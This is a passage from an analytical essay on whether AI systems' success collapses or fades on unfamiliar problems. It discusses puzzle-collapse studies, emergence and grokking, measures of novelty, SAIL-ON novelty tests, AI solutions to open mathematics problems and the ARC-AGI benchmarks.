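Millière and Buckner report that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, became almost perfect at putting known words into known sentence structures. They still failed almost completely on new structures, such as a longer chain of phrases like "the cup on the table in the kitchen". Later work traced part of this failure to the notation for the answers, which weakens the evidence for a boundary between the two kinds of novelty. In the training examples, a phrase's role happened to correlate with its position. When researchers rewrote the examples without changing their meaning, the networks did significantly better.

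In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, so it had to work out each one's rules from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy on new instructions and made some of the same mistakes. According to Millière and Buckner, critics then found that it failed on trivial variations and could not handle more repetitions than its training had included. A person who can repeat an action three times can repeat it four times with hardly any extra strain on memory. So the failure is reasonable evidence that the network's method was less general than a person's, although it was much more general than the methods of 2018.

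### A cliff and a slope in the same answers

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem of secret training data by training small language models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the intermediate string as well as the answer. The researchers then changed how far the test problems were from the training problems:

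| Test problems | Exactly right | Edit distance (0 is perfect) | Overlap with the right text (1 is perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in training | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| New pairing of practised operations | 0.01% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| One practised operation and one new one | 0% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Only new operations | 0% | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Edit distance is roughly the share of letters that need correcting. Success collapses at the first step away from the training data when measured by exact match, but declines gradually by the other two measures. A model that gets one letter wrong in every answer scores 0% on exact match, however long the answers are.

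Partial credit can also be misleading. Models trained on every pairing of operations except two shifts in a row always got the reasoning right but almost never the answer, apparently because they began correctly and then finished with a more familiar operation. Models trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the other always got the answer right, because the order does not affect the result, but always got the intermediate string wrong. In both cases the models seem to have followed a familiar routine, so the partial credit does not reflect a partial grasp of the new one.

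The collapse was also easy to repair. Adding problems of the missing kind, at about 0.015% of the training data, was enough for the models to handle the new operations. This is evidence that more of the same kind of training can close the gap. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because the extra examples made the problems less novel. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four.

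Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on how much error can rise, set by the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The limit rises with the distance, but a pairing that never occurs in training is at distance 1, where the limit allows complete failure. The limit is therefore the same for all three kinds of new problem in the table, and it does not predict a gradual decline across them.

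Larger models showed similar trends after further training on these puzzles. But the models trained from scratch had seen only letter puzzles, so they had no wider knowledge to draw on.

### Longer puzzles

The best-known collapse in the recent literature mainly involves problems getting harder rather than less familiar. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks leaves these rules unchanged but raises the minimum number of moves, which is 2^n − 1 for n disks, from 7 for three disks to 1,023 for ten.

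In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They checked 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more, and giving them the solution procedure did not help. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took the result as further evidence that they cannot reason reliably beyond their training distribution. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* replied that the Apple researchers had overlooked more mundane explanations.

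Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, proposed several other explanations for the failures. One of the other puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted these cases as failures. Models also sometimes stopped listing moves on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Some lists were too long to fit in the output. At about 10 tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 of a 13-disk one. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

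Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases and the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the collapse began well within the limits, and that in eight-disk puzzles the first mistake usually came at around move 40 of 255. Their argument is stronger on this point. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had difficulty at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth in legal moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

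Lawsen's programs show that the models could state the method, though they may have remembered a well-known program. Carrying out a method is a different ability from stating it. For example, many people who know long division would make a mistake somewhere in a 200-digit problem.

### How small mistakes make a cliff

Suppose that a system uses the right method but has a small, constant chance of a slip on each move, and that any slip ruins the attempt. Its chance of solving the puzzle is p^(2^n − 1), where p is the chance of getting one move right:

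| Disks | Moves | Success with 1% slips | Success with 0.1% slips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

If a system has a 1% chance of error on each move, its chance of solving the puzzle drops from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. The drop looks sudden because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, while the error rate per move stays the same. When plotted against the number of moves, the chance of success declines gradually, halving with every 69 extra moves.

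The real models did not behave quite like this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move puzzle almost every time. If it made mistakes often enough for the first to come at around move 40, it should have failed about half the time, so something about the longer puzzles made each move less reliable.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. At each step, a model has to pick out the few relevant items from a long text full of similar ones. Its attention is always slightly off, and the errors add up as the text gets longer. They do no harm until their total crosses a threshold, and then the model writes the wrong token. From this the researchers derived a formula for accuracy:

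a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r measures the noise, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are standard mathematical functions (the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions). If q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares it, for r = 0.0001, with constant independent slips of about 0.46% per step, which give the same accuracy at length 100:

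| Length | Accumulating errors | Independent slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accumulating errors produce a stretch of nearly perfect work and then a steep fall, with no change of method anywhere.

The researchers tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks at random, so that models could not recite a memorized solution, and supplied an explicit procedure. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the curve, whereas assuming that slips are independent generally gave a poor fit to the data. But a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves of this shape, and a version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. The experiment shows that a collapse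 need not mean a loss of reasoning, but it does not prove that attention errors are the cause.

Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out one kind of small error. When they turned off the randomness in DeepSeek R1's choice of words, its accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. But turning off that randomness would not remove the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arise inside the network.

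The formula failed completely in one case: Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at ordinary addition, which varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When the prompt made the model follow one fixed procedure, the formula fitted again. The researchers suspect that the model had been switching between methods for different lengths. If so, an average score would have hidden the difference in method.

### Newer models and other puzzles

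In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly on larger ones, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvement on one type of puzzle did not carry over to others. The collapse therefore also occurred in models released after early 2025, though newer ones have since appeared.

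Their interpretation is less convincing. They hypothesise that accuracy would decline gradually with real reasoning and collapse with pattern matching. But they also calculate that a constant chance of error on each move makes success at the Tower of Hanoi collapse sharply, so a system that reasons perfectly well apart from occasional slips would collapse too. They define the collapse point as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest, and every declining curve has such a point, however gradual the decline. The invented systems Step and Slope, which share a midpoint but differ greatly in steepness, would have the same collapse point. The lack of transfer between puzzles is better evidence for their view, because slips alone would not explain why progress on one puzzle doesn't help with another.

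*LEAD* (2026) uses a sharper design that separates knowing what to do from keeping track of what has happened. The prompt contains the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or a puzzle with jumping checkers, and the model has to write down both its move and the resulting position. This shows whether the model chose a wrong move from a correctly recorded position or chose the right move and recorded the result incorrectly. In one version, the model sees only the current position, so a long history can't confuse it.

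Larger puzzles are not always harder. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can ferry the others across one at a time, repeating a simple routine over 197 crossings. With room for three, there are far fewer ways to succeed. If success were plotted against the number of pairs, it would fall and then recover, so a sharp drop at five pairs would not mark the limit of what the model can do.

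Familiarity may matter here too. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi, failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. They suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web. If they are right, we can learn more about novel problems from this comparison than from the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. But they had no access to the training data, and the two puzzles also differ in how many moves a player can choose from at each step.

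### Sudden growth

Similar arguments arise when the problems stay the same and the system improves. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on several kinds of arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and then improved sharply. Results like these seem to suggest that there is an important threshold, or even a difference in kind.

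The earlier example of a project with 20 unfamiliar problems suggests another explanation. The same arithmetic applies to a task with 20 independent steps, and the average number of correct steps rises much more evenly than success on the whole task:

| Success on each step | Correct steps, on average | Success on the whole task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
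| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 90% adds 11 percentage points to success on the whole task. Raising it from 95% to 99% adds 46 points, though the improvement on each step is less than half as large. Someone who measured only whole-task success would therefore see a long period of failure followed by a sudden jump.

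In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most reported cases of emergence result from the choice of measure. When they regraded GPT-3 models' arithmetic by counting the wrong characters, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough measure. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress.

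This reply makes a jump in scores much weaker evidence of a jump in ability. The jumps still matter, since a program that is 95% correct may not run at all. Partial credit does not always measure progress towards the ability in question, as the letter puzzles showed. The reply also leaves open whether a network changes its method as it grows, because a smooth score could hide such a change.

Success on whole tasks may also be higher than this arithmetic predicts. If a system gets 95% of steps right but completes 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%, it may be catching its own mistakes. Repairing four out of five mistakes would cut its error rate from 5% to 1% per step, which would account for the 82%. Dennett thought that people owe some of their robustness to noticing mistakes early, and a system that began to do this could improve very quickly on long tasks. The same caution applies to the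 rapid rise in scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles after years of low results, and to the steadier growth of the evaluation group METR's time horizon, which tracks how long a task models can complete.

Sudden improvement during training is harder to attribute to grading. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic with remainders. In addition modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 gives 3, the remainder when 100 is divided by 97. One network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It had learned those entries almost perfectly after about 1,000 steps but did badly on the rest until it had trained for hundreds of times longer, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The researchers called this grokking. Each answer was a single number, so a long chain of steps could not have created the jump.

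In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed how a similar network worked. It had learned addition modulo 113 by treating numbers as angles and combining them using trigonometry, much as we add hours by turning the hand of a clock. This mechanism had grown steadily while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. Accuracy rose suddenly later, as the network lost the answers it had memorised.

Grokking is better evidence for deciding between the positions than any of the collapses. Like the network that learned to trace variables through programs, this one learned a general method through ordinary training, so the strict claim that improvement through such training cannot produce one is false in this case. Accuracy on unseen sums did not reveal the change until it was almost complete. The main limitation is that the unseen sums came from the same small table as the training sums. This is local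 generalisation in Chollet's sense, and it does not show whether a general method for entirely new tasks would develop in the same way.

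## Measuring how new a problem is

The unseen sums in the grokking experiments were new to the networks, but not very new. To plot success against unfamiliarity, we need to measure how new each problem is, or at least rank problems by newness. Some proposals compare a problem with the training data, and others compare its solution with the solutions a system already has. Test designers can also ensure that a problem is new without measuring how new it is, by changing the rules of a game or choosing a problem that nobody has solved.

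### Distance from the training data

The simplest way to check whether a test question is new is to search the training text for runs of words from the question. This catches copies but misses old problems with new names and numbers. If the training text is secret, only the developer can run this check.

Statistical distances compare whole collections of problems. Ilievski and colleagues mention two common ones, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence takes the logarithm of how many times as common each kind of problem is in the test as in training, and averages it over the test problems. Suppose half the sums in a test are long. If 10% of the training sums were long, the divergence is 0.74 bits. If 1% were long, it is 2.33 bits. If none were, it is infinite. It would also be infinite if the missing problems were chess puzzles, so the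 divergence doesn't show how different a missing kind of problem is from the training problems.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far, on average, we would have to move the training problems to turn them into the test problems. If the training problems are all two-digit sums and the test problems are all three-digit sums, the distance is one digit. For ten-digit test sums, it is eight. But the distance depends on which features we choose to compare. If length is the only one, two-digit multiplication is at distance zero from two-digit addition.

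To measure how new a single problem is, researchers often use a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent texts or images. They measure how close the problem's embedding is to the nearest ones from training. This handles rewording much better than searching for shared words. However, a question about walking to a car wash probably has an embedding very close to that of a question about walking to a coffee shop, even though the two need different answers.

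According to Ilievski and colleagues, the standard proxy for familiarity in language models is perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. If the model gives each word a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each word 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Perplexity can be calculated without access to the training data, and it depends on the model's own experience, as a measure of novelty should. But it only measures how surprising a problem's wording is. The car-wash question uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, yet it misled most models. Copying a string of random letters is easy, even though the string has very high perplexity.

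### What the training solutions leave over

Chollet compares solutions instead. He treats a solution as a computer program and measures how much of it a system would still have to work out if it already had the shortest program that did perfectly in training. Write H(S) for the length of the shortest program that produces a solution S, and H(S | R) for the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can use R. If S is the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the test, and R is the shortest program that does perfectly in training, then

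generalisation difficulty = H(S | R) / H(S)

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. If R, the training solution, also works on the test, the difficulty is 0 or nearly 0. If S needs 200 bits that R cannot supply, the difficulty is 0.2, and if R is no help, it is 1. (Chollet's text describes this fraction as the part of S that R explains, but his formula gives the part that R leaves unexplained.) A version for two tasks replaces R with the solution of an earlier task. Another version also lets the program use everything that was in the system before training began, so that methods the developer built in do not count as new.

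Chollet's example has three points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits them is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The test point lies between the training points, so this is interpolation in geometric terms, but the simplest training solution still fails, so Chollet's measure captures a kind of newness that distance would miss.

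It would also count two long additions as nearly the same problem. But like Solomonoff's method, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which we can usually only estimate. We also need to know a solution before we can say how new the problem was. And a problem that counts as only slightly new could still take an enormous search to solve, because a missing part only 30 bits long is one of about a billion possibilities.

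### Two games, one program

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a practical way to measure how new a problem is. The benchmark is a set of small games without instructions, and its designers wanted each game to differ from the others and from existing video games. They tested whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

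Here are three invented pairs of games, with the lengths of their solution programs in lines:

| Pair | Separate programs | Combined length | One program for both | Saving | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 300 and 300 | 600 | 290 | 52% | Too alike |
| B | 300 and 300 | 600 | 330 | 45% | Different enough |
| C | 300 and 500 | 800 | 720 | 10% | Different enough |

Pair B shows how lenient the test is. Once we have a program for one of its games, we need only about 30 more lines for the other. That makes the second game roughly 10% new by Chollet's ratio, but it still passes.

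If programmers always found the shortest solutions, hardly any pair of games could fail the test. A program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest program for either. Combining the two shortest programs could therefore save at most 50%, and only if they were equally long and one program of that length solved both games. Pair A fails with a saving above 50% only because its separate programs were longer than necessary. The test is useful for removing near-duplicates, but a pass is weak evidence that two games are very different.

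The test also compares ways of winning, but much of the work in these games is finding out the rules. Two games might need completely different programs to win, yet a player could learn the rules of both by pressing every key and watching what moves. The designers also can't compare their games with everything an AI company has used in training. The ARC Prize Foundation itself warns that a developer can generate millions of similar tasks and train on them, which makes even a secret test familiar to the AI.

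### New levels

Video games are a convenient source of new problems, because a program can generate as many levels as an experimenter wants. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on others from the same generator. The difference between the two success rates, called the generalisation gap, measures how much of an agent's skill depended on the levels it had practised. Even agents trained on 16,000 levels did better on those than on new ones. The same group's Procgen benchmark extended the design to 16 games, and in some of them agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

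Experimenters control how much the agents practise and know exactly which levels they have seen, which is rarely possible with language models. But the new levels differ only in ways the generator allows. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the far right. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it, agents that had learned to finish new levels often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Tests on thousands of unseen levels had not shown that the agents were heading for the far right rather than the coin. Moving the coin gave them a novel problem, although people would hardly notice the change.

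### Changing the rules

DARPA (2019) announced the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a research programme on more disruptive changes. Its manager, Ted Senator, asked people to imagine the rules of chess changing mid-game. USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020) reports that the programme began in November 2019 and was due to continue until 2023. Some teams built agents, while others invented changes to test them with. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a Monopoly test in which the evaluators kept the details of the changes from the agent's developers. The developers could not prepare the agent for any specific change, so the changes were new in Chollet's stricter sense.

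Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, list the programme's eight classes of novelty. *NovPhy* has an example of each, based on the game Angry Birds, in which players fire birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs:

| What is new | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways |
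| Actions | An existing upward air current becomes stronger |
| Relations | The slingshot is on the right instead of the left |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic |
| Rules | Gravity is reversed |
| Goals | The air current now tries to push objects down |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies |

The classes help designers test more than one sort of surprise, but they are less useful as a scale because they describe what has changed, not by how much. A new colour may completely confuse an agent that finds pigs by their colour, while reversed gravity may hardly matter to one that recalculates every shot. The boundaries between classes are also unclear. According to *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023), the classes were meant to be mutually exclusive, but an air current that starts pushing down could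 count as a new action or a new goal.

SAIL-ON researchers added grades of easy, medium and hard. Doctor and colleagues explain that these refer to how difficult it is to cope with the change. If we plotted success against these grades, it should fall from easy to hard almost by definition, so we would learn little about unfamiliarity.

### Detection and recovery

In a SAIL-ON trial, an agent plays a random number of normal tasks before the change occurs, and the change then lasts until the end of the trial. In some trials the agent has to notice the change for itself. *NovPhy* gives the programme's two measures of detection. One is the share of trials in which the agent raises no false alarm before the change and at least one correct alarm after it. The other is the average delay in those trials, counted in novel tasks up to and including the one in which the agent raises the alarm.

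Suppose an agent plays ten trials. It gives a false alarm in two, misses the change in two, and detects it in the other six, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 novel tasks. Its detection rate is 60% and its average delay is 2 novel tasks. Both numbers are needed because the delay leaves out the missed trials, so an agent that noticed only the most obvious changes could still have a perfect delay of 1.

False alarms matter in practice too. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater robot whose planning software had worked in a simulator, where sensor readings changed only when something had really changed. In the sea the readings varied constantly. Software of this kind keeps reporting discrepancies and making new plans, so the robot may freeze or drift off course. Like R2D1 in Dennett's story, it spends its time on differences that do not matter.

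To measure recovery, researchers follow the success rate after the change. *NovelGym* (2024) defines the immediate impact as success before the change minus success just after it. *NovPhy* uses the average success rate over all the novel tasks, and the average over only the last few. Take two invented agents that both succeed 90% of the time beforehand and then face ten novel tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Tasks 7–10 | Average of all ten | Average of last three |
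| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 20% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Slow | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 44% | 80% |

The immediate impact is 70 percentage points for Quick and 90 for Slow. Both end at 80%, so the final average is the same for both, and only the average over all ten tasks shows that Quick recovered sooner. Someone who tested the agents on only the first novel task would conclude that both had collapsed, so whether success appears to collapse or fade can depend on how long the tester waits.

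The score also depends on what the agent is compared with. The Monopoly evaluators divided the agent's win rate after the change by a baseline agent's win rate before it. If the agent drops from 60% to 45% and the baseline agent used to win 45% of its games, the score is 1.0, which looks perfect even though the agent has lost a quarter of its wins. This measure rewards strong players, whether or not they are robust. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scenario in which an agent that suffers no losses gets 1 point for destroying the target and half a point for leaving it alone. An agent that recognises its limits and stops therefore scores higher than one that carries on and fails badly.

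No task in *NovPhy* can be solved without dealing with the change. The paper tested 11 agents and a group of people. Some agents that were good at the normal tasks did much worse after the change, and those that recovered usually took longer than people did. These were game-playing agents from 2023 or earlier that had trained on normal versions of the same tasks, so the results are weak evidence about present-day models, but the design would work just as well for testing them.

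### Problems newer than the training data

A simpler way to test a language model on new problems is to use ones written after its training ended. Ilievski and colleagues cite a study by Li and Flanigan, who found that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on every benchmark published before its release and much worse on those published later. The likely reason is that the older tests had leaked into its training data.

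The later tests could also have been harder, so comparing scores over time requires checking whether difficulty changed. Suppose a model scores 80% on last year's exam and 60% on this year's. If people score 70% on both, the model probably had an unfair advantage last year. If people's scores also drop by 20 points, the second exam may simply be harder.

A problem written after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data, but similar problems may have been. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets new problems every year, and contestants prepare by practising on decades of old ones. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt treated gold-medal performance at the Olympiad as a good baseline for what to expect of the best models at the time. Those models had solved new problems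 of a very familiar type.

Demis Hassabis has proposed moving the date much further back. According to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The problem would be new to the system because no text from before 1911 contains the answer, and the result could be marked reliably because physicists agree on what the answer is.

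This test would be hard to run cleanly. A single later footnote, or a modern introduction to an old book, could reveal the theory. The people who build the system also know the theory, and might steer the system toward it through their choice of texts and questions. Much less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a modern language model, so a failure could be due to a lack of data.

A success would not show how far the system had gone beyond its training, either. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, recognised the link between gravity and acceleration, and predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry he would need. We could measure the degree of robustness by varying the cutoff date for the training texts. A system that succeeds with texts up to 1914 but fails with texts up to 1911 needs more of the answer in advance than one that succeeds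 with texts up to 1905.

### Open mathematical problems

Mathematics has a ready supply of problems that nobody has solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of these in the few months before December 2026. Only a few years earlier, people mocked the best models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

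These results rule out the simplest sceptical explanation, that models only repeat solutions from their training data. They also pass Chollet's stricter test, because the developers did not know the answers and so could not have built them in. The models also did not mainly search for counterexamples, which are odd cases that disprove a conjecture. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's October 2026 release, which covered 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given its model. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples.

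An unsolved problem can still be of a familiar kind. Probably nobody has ever added a given pair of random 100-digit numbers, but anyone who can add knows how. A problem can also stay open because few people have tried it. Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom wondered whether modern techniques, many of them unknown to Erdős, could solve the more obscure ones. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved. Some of these had been solved years earlier and were labeled "open" only because the site did not yet list a solution.

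Neglect cannot explain why the most famous problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, remain unsolved, since many experts have worked on them. But a famous problem comes with a large literature of partial results, failed attempts and related methods, and a model may have been trained on all of it. Such a problem can be extremely hard and still be closely related to material in the model's training data.

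The proofs offer better evidence of how new the work was. One of OpenAI's results shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new technical tool but describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Another result is about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because nobody could find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, and the model's proof doesn't use one.

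In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it, along with two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The model already had the trick, so both problems were less new by Chollet's measure. It still had to identify the trick as relevant, which is the ability that Fodor and Dreyfus thought machines would lack. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and remarked that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they reuse. A definition of handling novel problems that excludes recombining known methods would also exclude much of human mathematics.

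When people and models work together, it can also be hard to tell whose ideas solved a problem. Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a benchmark of 50 unsolved problems, counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. Epoch AI left out one solution because its authors could not separate their own reasoning from the model's and said that people had made some of the most important decisions. This rule suits claims about what AI can do alone, but it doesn't measure how new the ideas were.

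*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough background knowledge and where something can check their answers exactly. Mathematics offers both, so success there might not carry over to other fields. A model could be very robust to new theorems but much less so in a game with unknown rules, or in a field with few papers and no way to check an answer. Researchers could test part of this within mathematics, because people have written much more about some branches than others. If models solve a smaller share of problems in the less documented branches, among problems that experts consider equally hard, then unfamiliarity is reducing their success even in mathematics.

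## The ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar puzzles and games

ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) is a series of tests built from puzzles and games that require almost no specialist knowledge. François Chollet published the first in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. The first two tests use grid puzzles and the third uses small video games. Language models scored close to zero on the first and third until newer models suddenly did much better, so the results are directly relevant to whether robustness to novel problems arrives all at once.

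### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours, and a language model receives each colour as a number, such as 0 for black, 3 for green and 6 for magenta. Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than the real ones, with a slash between rows.

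| | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First example | 3 0 0 / 3 6 0 | 0 0 3 / 0 6 3 |
| Second example | 0 6 6 / 3 0 0 | 6 6 0 / 0 0 3 |
| Test | 6 0 3 / 3 3 0 | ? |

Mirroring the grid from left to right explains both examples, so the answer is 3 0 6 / 0 3 3. The first example alone might also suggest that green cells move to the right-hand edge and magenta cells stay where they are, but in the second example the magenta cells move too.

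Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The rules draw only on "core knowledge", such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist and can collide. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. For example, a solver might have to mirror the grid only if it contains magenta, and then recolour the largest shape. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's technical report on its third test, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

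ARC Prize (2025) describes the puzzles as relatively easy for people but hard or impossible for AI. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, at least two people found the solution within two attempts, though a typical person may not be able to solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 crowd-workers, who averaged 76% on one public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 64% on another.

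### Reasoning models and the first jump

Language models made very little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years, from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

*ARC-AGI-3* attributes the jump to reasoning at test time, the work a model does on a problem before it answers. The report argues that models without it can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, and as of March 2026 the latest of them still did poorly on the first test. It describes reasoning models as the first language models to show "non-zero fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to work out unfamiliar problems rather than rely on stored knowledge. On this view, older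 models had none of this ability and newer ones have it to varying degrees, so the difference is partly one of kind and partly one of degree.

Other programs have scored well above zero without reasoning in words. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 another team reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. A network with only 7 million weights, which won a paper award from ARC Prize in 2025, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. All of these systems did some work on the individual puzzle before answering, which fits the report's emphasis on test time. But they were specialised puzzle-solvers, so a good score doesn't by itself show that a system copes well with novel problems in general. And o3 had trained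 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so its score reflects practice as well as reasoning.

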